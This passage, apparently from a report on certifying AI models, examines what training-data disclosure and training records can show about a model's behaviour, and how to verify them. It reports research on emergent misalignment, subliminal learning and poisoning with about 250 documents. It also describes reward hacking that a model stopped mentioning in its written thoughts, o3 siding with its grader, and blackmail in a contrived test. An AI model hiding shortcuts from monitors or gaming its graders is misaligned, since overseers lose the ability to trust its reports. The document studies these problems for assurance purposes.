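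These tests show whether a law picks a good mix, which is what a developer wants to know. A certifier would want to know how far the predicted score was from the measured one. A law can pick the best mix and still predict scores badly, for example if its predictions are too optimistic by the same amount for every mix. Some methods are explicitly designed to rank mixes. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that one of them, RegMix, assumes that mixes keep roughly the same order when developers move from a small model to a large one. A certifier couldn't use that assumption alone to predict the large model's actual score.

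A more basic limitation for certification is that these laws predict average loss. Suppose a test text has 10 million tokens, 100 of them in replies to dangerous requests. If a change in the mix made the model about 150 times less likely to produce each token of the proper refusals, the loss on each of those 100 tokens would rise by about 5. The average loss over the whole text would rise by only 0.00005, and no mixing law is accurate enough to detect that. A developer could predict its model's loss almost perfectly without knowing that the model had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

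### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad output can change how it answers unrelated questions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad advice about subjects such as money. An inspector who read the insecure code would have expected the model to write insecure code, but probably would not have thought to check its answers to unrelated messages, such as a user saying they were bored.

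In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied what determines how bad the effect is. They mostly fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights, on datasets that included insecure code, risky financial advice and advice on car maintenance. They then asked the models questions from three sets: 24 from the original research, 320 on harmful subjects and 1,414 that ordinary users might ask. The models answered each question 50 or 100 times, and another language model scored the answers. The damage varied between questions. In one case, harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99, so a tester who chose the wrong questions could have missed the problem.

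Two of the datasets used chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, one with the most popular answer to each question and the other with the least popular. Training on the unpopular answers did more damage, but training on the popular ones also made the models broadly less aligned, and an inspector would have had no reason to reject those answers. This may be because any further training can overwrite some of what a model learned in its safety training. If so, the harm comes partly from the order of training, which a list of the datasets wouldn't reveal.

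Emergent misalignment is partly predictable, though. In most of the experiments, the better a model had learned its narrow dataset, the more misaligned it became. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and found none that gave a meaningfully safer model for the same amount of learning. The original model mattered too. They recorded its internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning, and could use this to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in the later scores.

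That is real predictive power, but a certifier couldn't get it from a description of the data. The researchers needed the original model's weights and scores from the fine-tuned model to fit their prediction. They could estimate how the model would answer new questions only after testing it on others, so a certifier would still have to test the model.

### A preference hidden in numbers

An inspector who read every training example would at least have some chance of spotting insecure code. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which no human reader could see it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on only those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

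In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with smaller, openly available models. For each dataset they generated 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers and threw out any that contained anything else. They then gave the student 50 differently worded prompts, 100 times each. In the most striking standard case, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

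The effect depended heavily on the fine-tuning setup, the animal and the model. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at "rank 8" adjusts 64,000. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32, faded at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and neither did any preference in Llama 3.1, another open model.

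The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves when its test system prompt matched the one used in training and when it did not. Each row uses the LoRA rank that gave the strongest effect with matching prompts.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
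|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The last row should concern certifiers because the same student model named wolves in nearly every answer under one harmless sentence of instructions and almost never under another. Someone who tested it only with the maker's default prompt would have concluded that it had no special tendency to name wolves.

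How much this matters for commercial models is unclear. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, so it may not arise in a developer's main training runs. But many companies customise models with LoRA because it is cheap. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough to predict the student's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), each teacher preferred one of four shades of red. When a student learned from a teacher that preferred vermilion, its preference for red and scarlet increased more than its preference for vermilion.

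Google DeepMind found something similar in a version of Gemini that had been fine-tuned on example answers but had not gone through reinforcement learning (Engels and Nanda, 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*). The model had traits that other models lacked, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. The obvious remedy is to delete the training examples that show the unwanted trait, but this often works surprisingly badly.

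Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the model that had written the example answers. For certain small groups of questions, deleting the examples didn't remove the behaviour, but keeping the questions and having a different model write the answers did. So which model wrote the answers could matter more than anything an inspector might find by reading them. The field in the EU's public summary that names the models used to generate synthetic data may therefore be more useful for predicting a model's behaviour than most of the descriptions of sources, and it would be more useful still if it gave the exact version of each model.

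O'Brien's filter worked well and DeepMind's didn't, perhaps because they had different targets. O'Brien and colleagues removed facts that a model can hardly learn without reading them, whereas DeepMind tried to remove a tendency to blackmail. A model has already read many stories about blackmail before post-training begins, so slight encouragement from the example answers may be enough to produce the behaviour. If this explanation is right, data filtering could support claims about missing knowledge but not claims about character.

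### 250 documents in a billion

Under the building rules, organic material below 1% is too little to affect a product's fire class. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 harmful documents were enough to corrupt a language model of any size they tested. In a dataset of a billion documents, 250 is 0.000025%, or 1/40,000 of the 1% threshold.

Random inspection is a poor way to find a small number of harmful documents. If 250 documents in a billion are harmful, an assessor who draws a million at random has about a 22% chance of drawing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the assessor would need to draw nearly 12 million. These figures assume that the assessor recognises a harmful document on sight. At one minute each, a million documents would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

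A program can scan the whole dataset instead. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter over hundreds of billions of tokens in about a day and a half on 80 processors. But if a program wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless documents in a set of a billion, the assessor would have a million false alarms and at most 250 real finds, or one for every 4,000 false alarms. Someone must also specify what the program should look for. That is possible for a list of terms about viruses, but harder for an attack that nobody has described yet. A filter that keeps only numbers, for example, would have let through all of the wolf-loving teacher's lists.

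Honest disclosure doesn't solve this problem. Much of a typical dataset comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, so a developer could describe its sources accurately without knowing they contain the 250 documents. Even proof that the developer had used exactly the declared data wouldn't rule out the harmful documents, because they would be part of that data. Glued timber doesn't have this problem, since adding a few splinters to a beam doesn't change how it burns.

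Knowing the sources of the training data can help a certifier judge whether one model is a lower risk than another, but it can't show that a model is free of hidden flaws. For example, an outsider has fewer opportunities to tamper with the training data if it comes entirely from a closed archive of licensed textbooks than if it comes from last month's web pages.

### Different training, different conduct

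Two models can also behave differently because of how their developers trained them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. During reinforcement learning, reasoning models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google penalized these shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty accidentally also applied to the thoughts the model writes out before it answers.

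Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's thoughts over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

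In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the thoughts, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google doesn't say that the two runs used identical data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, and the run with the mistake was a small one that didn't contribute to any released model. But the penalty wasn't part of the data. A developer could describe every dataset in full, add that it used reinforcement learning with a penalty for shortcuts, and be telling the truth about both runs, even though one produced a model that was much harder to monitor. To tell the runs apart, a certifier would need the code that calculated the rewards and a record of which parts of the model's output that code evaluated.

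The mistake matters more as reinforcement learning grows. On balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert gives the example of Beam, a model whose developer used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks of pretraining, then about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much processor time, and the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during it.

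In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the text it learns from doesn't exist until training begins. A developer can list the tasks and scoring rules in advance, but not the attempts themselves. The result also depends on how and when the model is rewarded. Disclosure forms that cover mainly the sources of the data will therefore capture a shrinking share of what shapes a model.

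Even knowing the type of training may not be enough to predict how a model will behave. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader as reinforcement learning went on. They taught versions of o3 from different stages of training that the grader wanted one thing and someone else, such as the users, wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the difference could lie in the models, the tasks or the amount of training. Still, a certifier who had used the o3 result to predict Olmo 3's behavior would have been wrong.

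### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Data attribution aims to identify which training examples cause which behaviour, so that an inspector would at least know which data to examine. In the simplest definition, an example's effect is the difference between a model trained on it and an otherwise identical model trained without it. *Deep Ignorance* measured this difference for an entire subject by training models with and without data on that subject.

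Nobody can retrain a model once for every source in a large dataset. To measure the effect of 100 sources by leaving out one at a time, the Olmo 3 team would have to repeat its six weeks of pretraining 100 times, which would take more than 11 years on the same machines. Researchers therefore estimate an example's effect from how it adjusts the weights, without training a new model.

Even a perfect method of measuring each example's effect could miss the cause of a behaviour, because examples can substitute for one another. Suppose 1,000 examples teach the same bad habit and any 100 of them would be enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, although together they are entirely responsible for the habit. Something similar may be happening in Engels and Nanda's results, since the behaviour survived when they deleted small groups of examples. They write that they still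 don't know which examples, or which characteristics of them, carry the traits that remain after filtering.

Attribution also starts with a behaviour that somebody has already observed and traces it back to the training data. This is useful for investigating an incident or deciding whether to remove a source before training the next model, but a certifier wants to know about behaviours that nobody has noticed yet.

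### A theory of training

In construction, understanding fire lets people predict from a material's composition how it will perform. A theory of how training changes a model could similarly let them predict from its training data how the model will behave. In late 2026, researchers proposed two closely related theories of this kind for reinforcement learning.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

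Change in average trait = Cov(w, s) / w̄ + E(w · Δs) / w̄

In biology, *s* is an individual's level of the trait, *w* is its number of offspring and w̄ is the average number. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term measures changes in the trait between parent and offspring. In reinforcement learning, the model's possible answers take the place of the individuals, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more common.

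Suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user. Flattery itself isn't rewarded, but the flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, perhaps because the model flatters more on questions it finds easy. If a round of training multiplied the frequency of each answer in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers would rise from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same result. The first term is the covariance of 0.05 divided by the average reward of 0.5, which is 0.1, and the second is zero because the answers themselves don't change. Real training takes much smaller steps, but flattery would keep spreading as long as it was correlated with higher rewards.

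The paper first applies the equation to a toy model that only chooses from a fixed list of actions. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward didn't depend on either. In experiments with small language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked how the traits changed during training.

The other theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, comes from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It divides the change in a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training tasks will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as trying to please the grader. If this holds for large models, a wide range of training tasks,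 which looks like a strength on a disclosure form, could also be a warning sign.

Composition-based assurance lacks a relation of this kind between training and behavior, so the work is promising. But neither theory yet lets a certifier predict a model's behavior from a description of its data. To calculate the covariance for flattery, someone must first think to look for flattery, then sample the model's answers during training, score them for flattery and compare the scores with the rewards. The calculation also holds for only one stretch of training at a time, because the model's answers change as it learns.

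A certifier could do this work after training if the developer had kept the right material, including intermediate versions of the model, samples of its answers and the reward for each. Neither of the EU's forms requires developers to keep any of this.

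## How can an outsider check that a model was trained as its developer says?

An outsider who can only query a finished model usually can't tell whether a particular text was in its training data. Much stronger checks are possible if the developer keeps a training record (a log of the data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model). Researchers have tried such checks on language models with up to 13 billion weights, but the most rigorous ones are still far too slow for a full training run.

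A training record matters most for claims that something is absent, such as "the developer used no unlicensed books". A certifier needs evidence that the licensed text alone produced the model's weights to rule out the undisclosed use of pirated books.

### Asking the finished model

Membership inference means working out from a model's responses whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried it on classification models from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. With a language model, the simplest test measures the loss, or prediction error, on the text, which is usually slightly lower after the model has trained on it. But a plain weather report may get a lower loss than a difficult poem even if the model trained on the poem but not the report. Better tests correct for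 difficulty, for example by comparing the loss with that of a reference model that never trained on the text.

Researchers often grade these tests by their AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran six published tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found none significantly better than guessing. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used far more computing power, training 128 reference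 models for each test. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, on models with up to about a billion weights.

Some earlier papers reported much better results, partly because of a flaw in their test sets. One popular test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen texts. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple word-counting program could tell the two groups apart better than the best published test, without using the model.

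The cleanest evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The official model had the same training data in the same order, apart from these insertions, so it was a nearly ideal reference and a better one than any real investigator would have.

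Even so, when the researchers set the test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of those that had appeared once in training. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of text raised this to 31.4%. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. Either test would wrongly flag about 99 of the other articles. The basic test would correctly flag about 4 and the refined test about 31, so even with the refined test, most of the flagged articles would not have been in the training data.

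A negative result is even less informative. If a certifier initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a document was in the data, a negative result from the basic test lowers that only to about 49%.

Documents are easier to detect in training data when they are repeated or tested as a group. Banaei and colleagues could detect most scientific papers once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a better position than someone with a single essay. But this test requires a close reference model and comparable documents that the developer certainly didn't use, and an outsider rarely has either for a commercial model.

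Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't measure how often a test would accuse an innocent developer, because that would require retraining the model without the disputed text. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that provably limits the share of false identifications in a list of suspected texts. Even if that limit holds, a text missing from the list could still have been in the training data.

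Zhang and colleagues recommend planting evidence in advance. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later check whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than other numbers. The chance that the number would rank among the top 1,000 of the billion possibilities by luck is at most one in a million. If a model reproduces long passages of an article, a court might also accept that it was trained on that article. These methods can show that a developer used a particular text, but a publisher that finds no trace of its number can't conclude that the developer left its articles out, because the model may have trained on them without memorising the number.

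### Fixing the record in advance

A developer can publish the cryptographic hash of a secret dataset, which is a simple form of *commitment*. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the dataset or find two different datasets with the same hash. If a certifier later receives the dataset and calculates the same hash, the developer hasn't changed the dataset since publishing the hash.

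For a large dataset, the developer can arrange the hashes in a tree. It hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left at the top. Publishing that one hash commits the developer to every document. To prove later that a particular document was among a billion, the developer needs to reveal only that document and about 30 other hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the top one, so the other documents stay secret.

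A commitment to the data doesn't show what the developer trained on, because the developer could commit to the licensed text and train on the novels. The record must therefore also contain commitments to the model's weights at regular intervals, the order of the data, and the code and settings. It must also include the optimizer state, the running figures that the training program uses to calculate the size of its next adjustments. The training between two saved versions of the model is called a segment. Anyone with the weights and optimizer state at the start of a segment, and the data and code for it, can calculate roughly what the weights should be at the end.

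### Re-running part of the training

This allows a spot check:

1. The developer trains the model and commits to the record.
2. The certifier chooses some segments at random, so the developer couldn't know in advance which ones to keep honest.
3. The developer hands over the saved versions and the data for those segments.
4. The certifier repeats the training in each segment and compares its result with the developer's.

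Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested a check that takes less computation. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model fits that text especially well, so a certifier can test whether each saved version shows this effect for the data that the record lists immediately before it. Other researchers later found ways to deceive these schemes.

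The fewer segments the developer altered, the more an outsider has to re-run to catch one. If 10 of 1,000 segments don't match the record, re-running 100 at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one of them, and re-running 260 has about a 95% chance. For the largest Olmo 3 model, re-running 26% of pretraining would take about 11 days on the machines that originally trained it.

This sampling is bad at catching small alterations. If a developer trains on 6 trillion tokens in 1,000 equal segments, each segment holds 6 billion tokens, enough for 60,000 novels. The whole folder of pirated books could fit into one segment. A certifier who re-ran 260 segments would have only a 26% chance of picking that one, and would have to re-run 950 to reach 95%. Spot checks are therefore better at showing that a developer broadly followed its declared procedure than at showing that it never used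 a particular source.

Even if the developer has reported a training segment honestly, rerunning it rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow over many steps. The certifier therefore needs a tolerance wide enough to accept these differences but narrow enough to catch cheating.

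*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets this tolerance by experiment. The method is for a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. Before the work starts, researchers or the company repeat a short stretch of honest training on several types of processor and record how much the gradients differ. (Gradients determine which way, and how strongly, the training program adjusts each weight.) After the training, a committee re-runs random segments and rejects the work if the gradients at the end of any segment differ by more than the tolerance.

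The check caught every shortcut the researchers tried, such as skipping a tenth of the data or calculating with lower precision. They also designed a manipulation that changed ten chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. It changed the model's next-token accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would not have exposed it. When they limited this kind of manipulation to what would pass the gradient check, it no longer changed any of the chosen predictions.

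The tolerance has to suit the particular training run. In the worst case, with a tolerance from a different dataset, the check rejected 1.1% of honest segments. If errors at that rate were independent, an honest developer with 25 sampled segments would have a 24% chance of failing.

Su and colleagues estimate that their method adds 14.3% to the computation for a fine-tuning run of a million steps when a committee of five re-runs 5% of the segments. That estimate is for a run that adjusts only about 25 million of the model's weights. The developer must also let the committee see the dataset, settings and sampled versions of the model. To discourage cheating in the other 95% of segments, the trainer pays a deposit, which it loses if any sampled segment fails the check. In their example, a deposit of about $493 is enough. A developer that wants to hide the use of pirated books would have far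 more at stake, so a certifier would need much larger penalties or more checks.

### Recording every update

A log that covers every update leaves fewer places to hide data than sampling, which can miss the one segment that matters. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes such a log, called a witness. Each time the training program adjusts the weights, a second program running alongside it adds an entry. The entry contains a hash of the data used and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The second program signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking the chain.

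The program also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the logged data produce the logged change. A verifier doesn't have to repeat the training. It needs the log, the initial state and the final weights to check that the log entries form an unbroken chain from that state to those weights.

An outsider can query the log to check whether the developer trained on a piece of text (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). An author could search for a passage from her novel without seeing the rest of the data, and a certifier could search for a whole catalogue of books. The search compares hashes, so it would presumably miss a translation or a paraphrase.

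The developer can keep its training method secret. It can also leave some of the data undeclared, but the verifier will then learn that such data exists. Liu and Sharma say their system can expose false claims that a text was included in training or withheld from it, if both the data and the weights are open. If only the weights are open, the system protects against the use of undeclared data but not against false claims that a text was withheld.

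The largest model tested had 2.02 billion weights. The log slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. These effects were measured over 100 million tokens, 1/60,000 of Olmo 3's data mix, so nobody yet knows how well the system would work over weeks of training on a thousand processors.

In tests on altered data, the system detected substitutions, additions and omissions almost every time once the changes were large enough to have a meaningful effect on a model. These tests spread the changes evenly over training. A change confined to a few updates would be harder to find, because an outsider who replays 1% of updates has a 95% chance of replaying an altered one only if about 300 were altered.

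The fast version also depends on a program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That may be good enough for a scientific leaderboard, one of their intended uses. A certifier of commercial models would want hired testers to try to break the program first.

### Proving the calculation without showing it

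A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Cryptographers first write the calculation as a long list of equations. Training consists largely of multiplications and additions, which fit this form well. The developer commits to the data and weights, then proves that it has numbers satisfying every equation.

The verifier can check this quickly because a random test will almost certainly expose an error. Two different straight lines meet at most once. If a developer claims that two lines are the same and the verifier compares them at one of a billion points, chosen at random, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Proof systems apply the same idea to much more complicated curves that represent entire layers of a model.

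*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. A later system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the field by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that a newer system can prove a fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds on a single processor.

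That is still about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving, which a company might accept for an important model. At the same slowdown, proving Olmo 3's six weeks of pretraining would take about 115 years on the original machines. The fine-tuning system's training is also easier to prove because it uses LoRA, which adjusts only a small addition to the model. The proof doesn't cover anything that happened before fine-tuning.

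Such a proof hides the data and the weights from the certifier but reveals the training procedure, which is built into the equations. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) links the proof to a committed list of data sources and licences. A certifier could then confirm that the model learned only from sources on the list, although someone would still have to check that the licences are genuine.

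Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what loss or other score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate that the main calculations take about 131 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the weights. The developer can't swap in a better model after seeing the test, which would be useful for certifying behaviour. But two developers with different training data could produce equally valid proofs, so the method can't verify what data a model was trained on.

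### Trusting a chip instead

Secure hardware offers a faster way to check. Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to inspect or alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. It can do this while keeping the program and the data secret.

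This could help verify a developer's claim that it filtered its data before training. The chip would certify that the filter turned dataset A into dataset B, and that the training program turned dataset B into the model's weights. The certifier would need to examine the two programs but not the data, which could stay inside the protected area.

A certificate that relies on secure hardware is only as trustworthy as the chip. Xia and colleagues describe such hardware as fast, but the certifier has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs on this hardware can still be open to attack. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on any manufacturer, but the developer would have to accept a thousandfold slowdown.

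The table compares the three methods for which researchers have measured the cost of checking a language model's training.

| Method | What the checker sees | What it can establish | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments with gradient checks | Data, settings and saved versions | Sampled segments followed the declared training, within a tolerance | 4 billion weights, with a small part adjusted | 14.3% more computation |
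| Training witnesses | Log, starting state and final weights | Which data the logged updates used, subject to random replays | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof, commitments and training procedure | Every proved step is a correct calculation from the committed data | 13 billion weights, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times as long per step |

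For now, a certifier of a large commercial model would probably have to combine methods. It could ask for a log of every update, re-run a random sample of segments on its own machines, and use zero-knowledge proofs only for a short stage that the developer particularly wants to keep secret. Protecting the developer's secrets during the inspection would depend partly on contracts and law.

### What complete openness allows

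Developers of fully open models make most of this machinery unnecessary by publishing the training record. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues at a Swedish university was possible only because the Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2's data, code, settings and intermediate versions. The researchers started from the version released at the beginning of mid-training, including its optimizer state. They used the published starting number for the random shuffle to reconstruct the order of 12.2 million chunks of text, then ran all 23,852 updates.

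The researchers deliberately changed about 0.2% of the chunks, so they weren't trying to reproduce the official weights. But an assessor could use the same material to repeat the stage without changes and compare the result with those weights. The stage used 50 billion tokens, only about 1% of the model's total, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the rest.

Publishing the training data also makes it much easier to check a claim that a text isn't in it. Before choosing their documents, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the data for shared passages of at least 40 words. They found and replaced 156 candidates that weren't as new as they had seemed. A novelist could search for her book in the same way and get a far better answer than any membership inference test could give, although the search would miss a paraphrase.

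Apertus, the Swiss model whose public summary got the best grades, is open in a similar way. Its developers have released their training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that prepare the data. An outsider can run the scripts to rebuild the dataset and look for a text in it. If a source has since changed or disappeared, the rebuilt dataset will differ from the one the developers used. An outsider could detect the difference if the developers published a hash of their dataset.

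Publication doesn't guarantee accuracy. The mismatch between two published versions of OLMo 2 1B was discovered because outsiders could calculate the hashes themselves. With a closed model, a similar mix-up could go unnoticed for years, even if the developer was honest.

### What a true record leaves open

A developer may have broken the law even if a certifier has confirmed that its training record is complete and correct. The record could prove that the developer trained on 18,000 pirated novels, or on files from a company that sold it a licence without the right to do so. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about secure hardware, which can confirm that a weather report came from a certain website but not that it is raining.

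The record also covers only one model's training. If the developer used synthetic examples, the certifier can confirm which ones and perhaps which model wrote them. The certifier would need a second record, from a different company, to find out whether that model was trained on pirated books.

An accurate training record also doesn't show that the model behaves well, because even experts can't reliably predict behaviour from training data. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written thoughts, the training program ran exactly as coded. A certifier who re-ran that training would have found that every segment matched the record, even though the model was taking more shortcuts without mentioning them.

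## What can test results certify, and what must be disclosed about them?

A certifier needs an equivalent of the type testing of steel bars to find out how an AI model behaves. Every copy of a model's files is identical, so the certifier only has to test one, but users will send the model requests that nobody has tried before. The certifier therefore samples requests instead of units, and the results apply to other requests only if the sample represents them.

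### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all requests. The chance that it handles *n* independent random requests without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

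p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, up to 5% of a mill's output could still be defective after 60 of its steel bars test sound. The exact formula gives nearly the same results. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the number of clean trials needed at 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the certifier would need 3 million clean trials.

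Public safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 questions. The well-known AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. A model that complies with one in 1,000 harmful requests has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure. A clean result limits the failure rate to 0.57%, which is good evidence that a model meets a 1% requirement, and Kaur thinks critics are wrong to dismiss such tests as nearly worthless. But for the rarest and most catastrophic failures, Kaur recommends that certifiers stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

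The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 requests came in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent requests. The limit would then be about 2% instead of 0.57%.

Even published figures may not allow this calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave at least one harmful answer to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users, could be from 0.2% to 1.2%.

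A failure rate also doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The classic Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 10,000 sessions with a coding agent reveal five kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.05%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary 95% limit, a developer who checks after every batch and stops at the first good figure has less than 95% confidence, because each check is another chance to get a good figure by luck.

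### A defined use, a minimum and a random sample

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that every certificate for an AI system should rest on this kind of statistics. Small changes in training can produce a very different model, so they think only random testing of the finished model can show whether it works. They set three conditions:

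1. a precise definition of the application domain, meaning the cases in which people will use the system
2. minimum performance requirements, derived from an analysis of the risks
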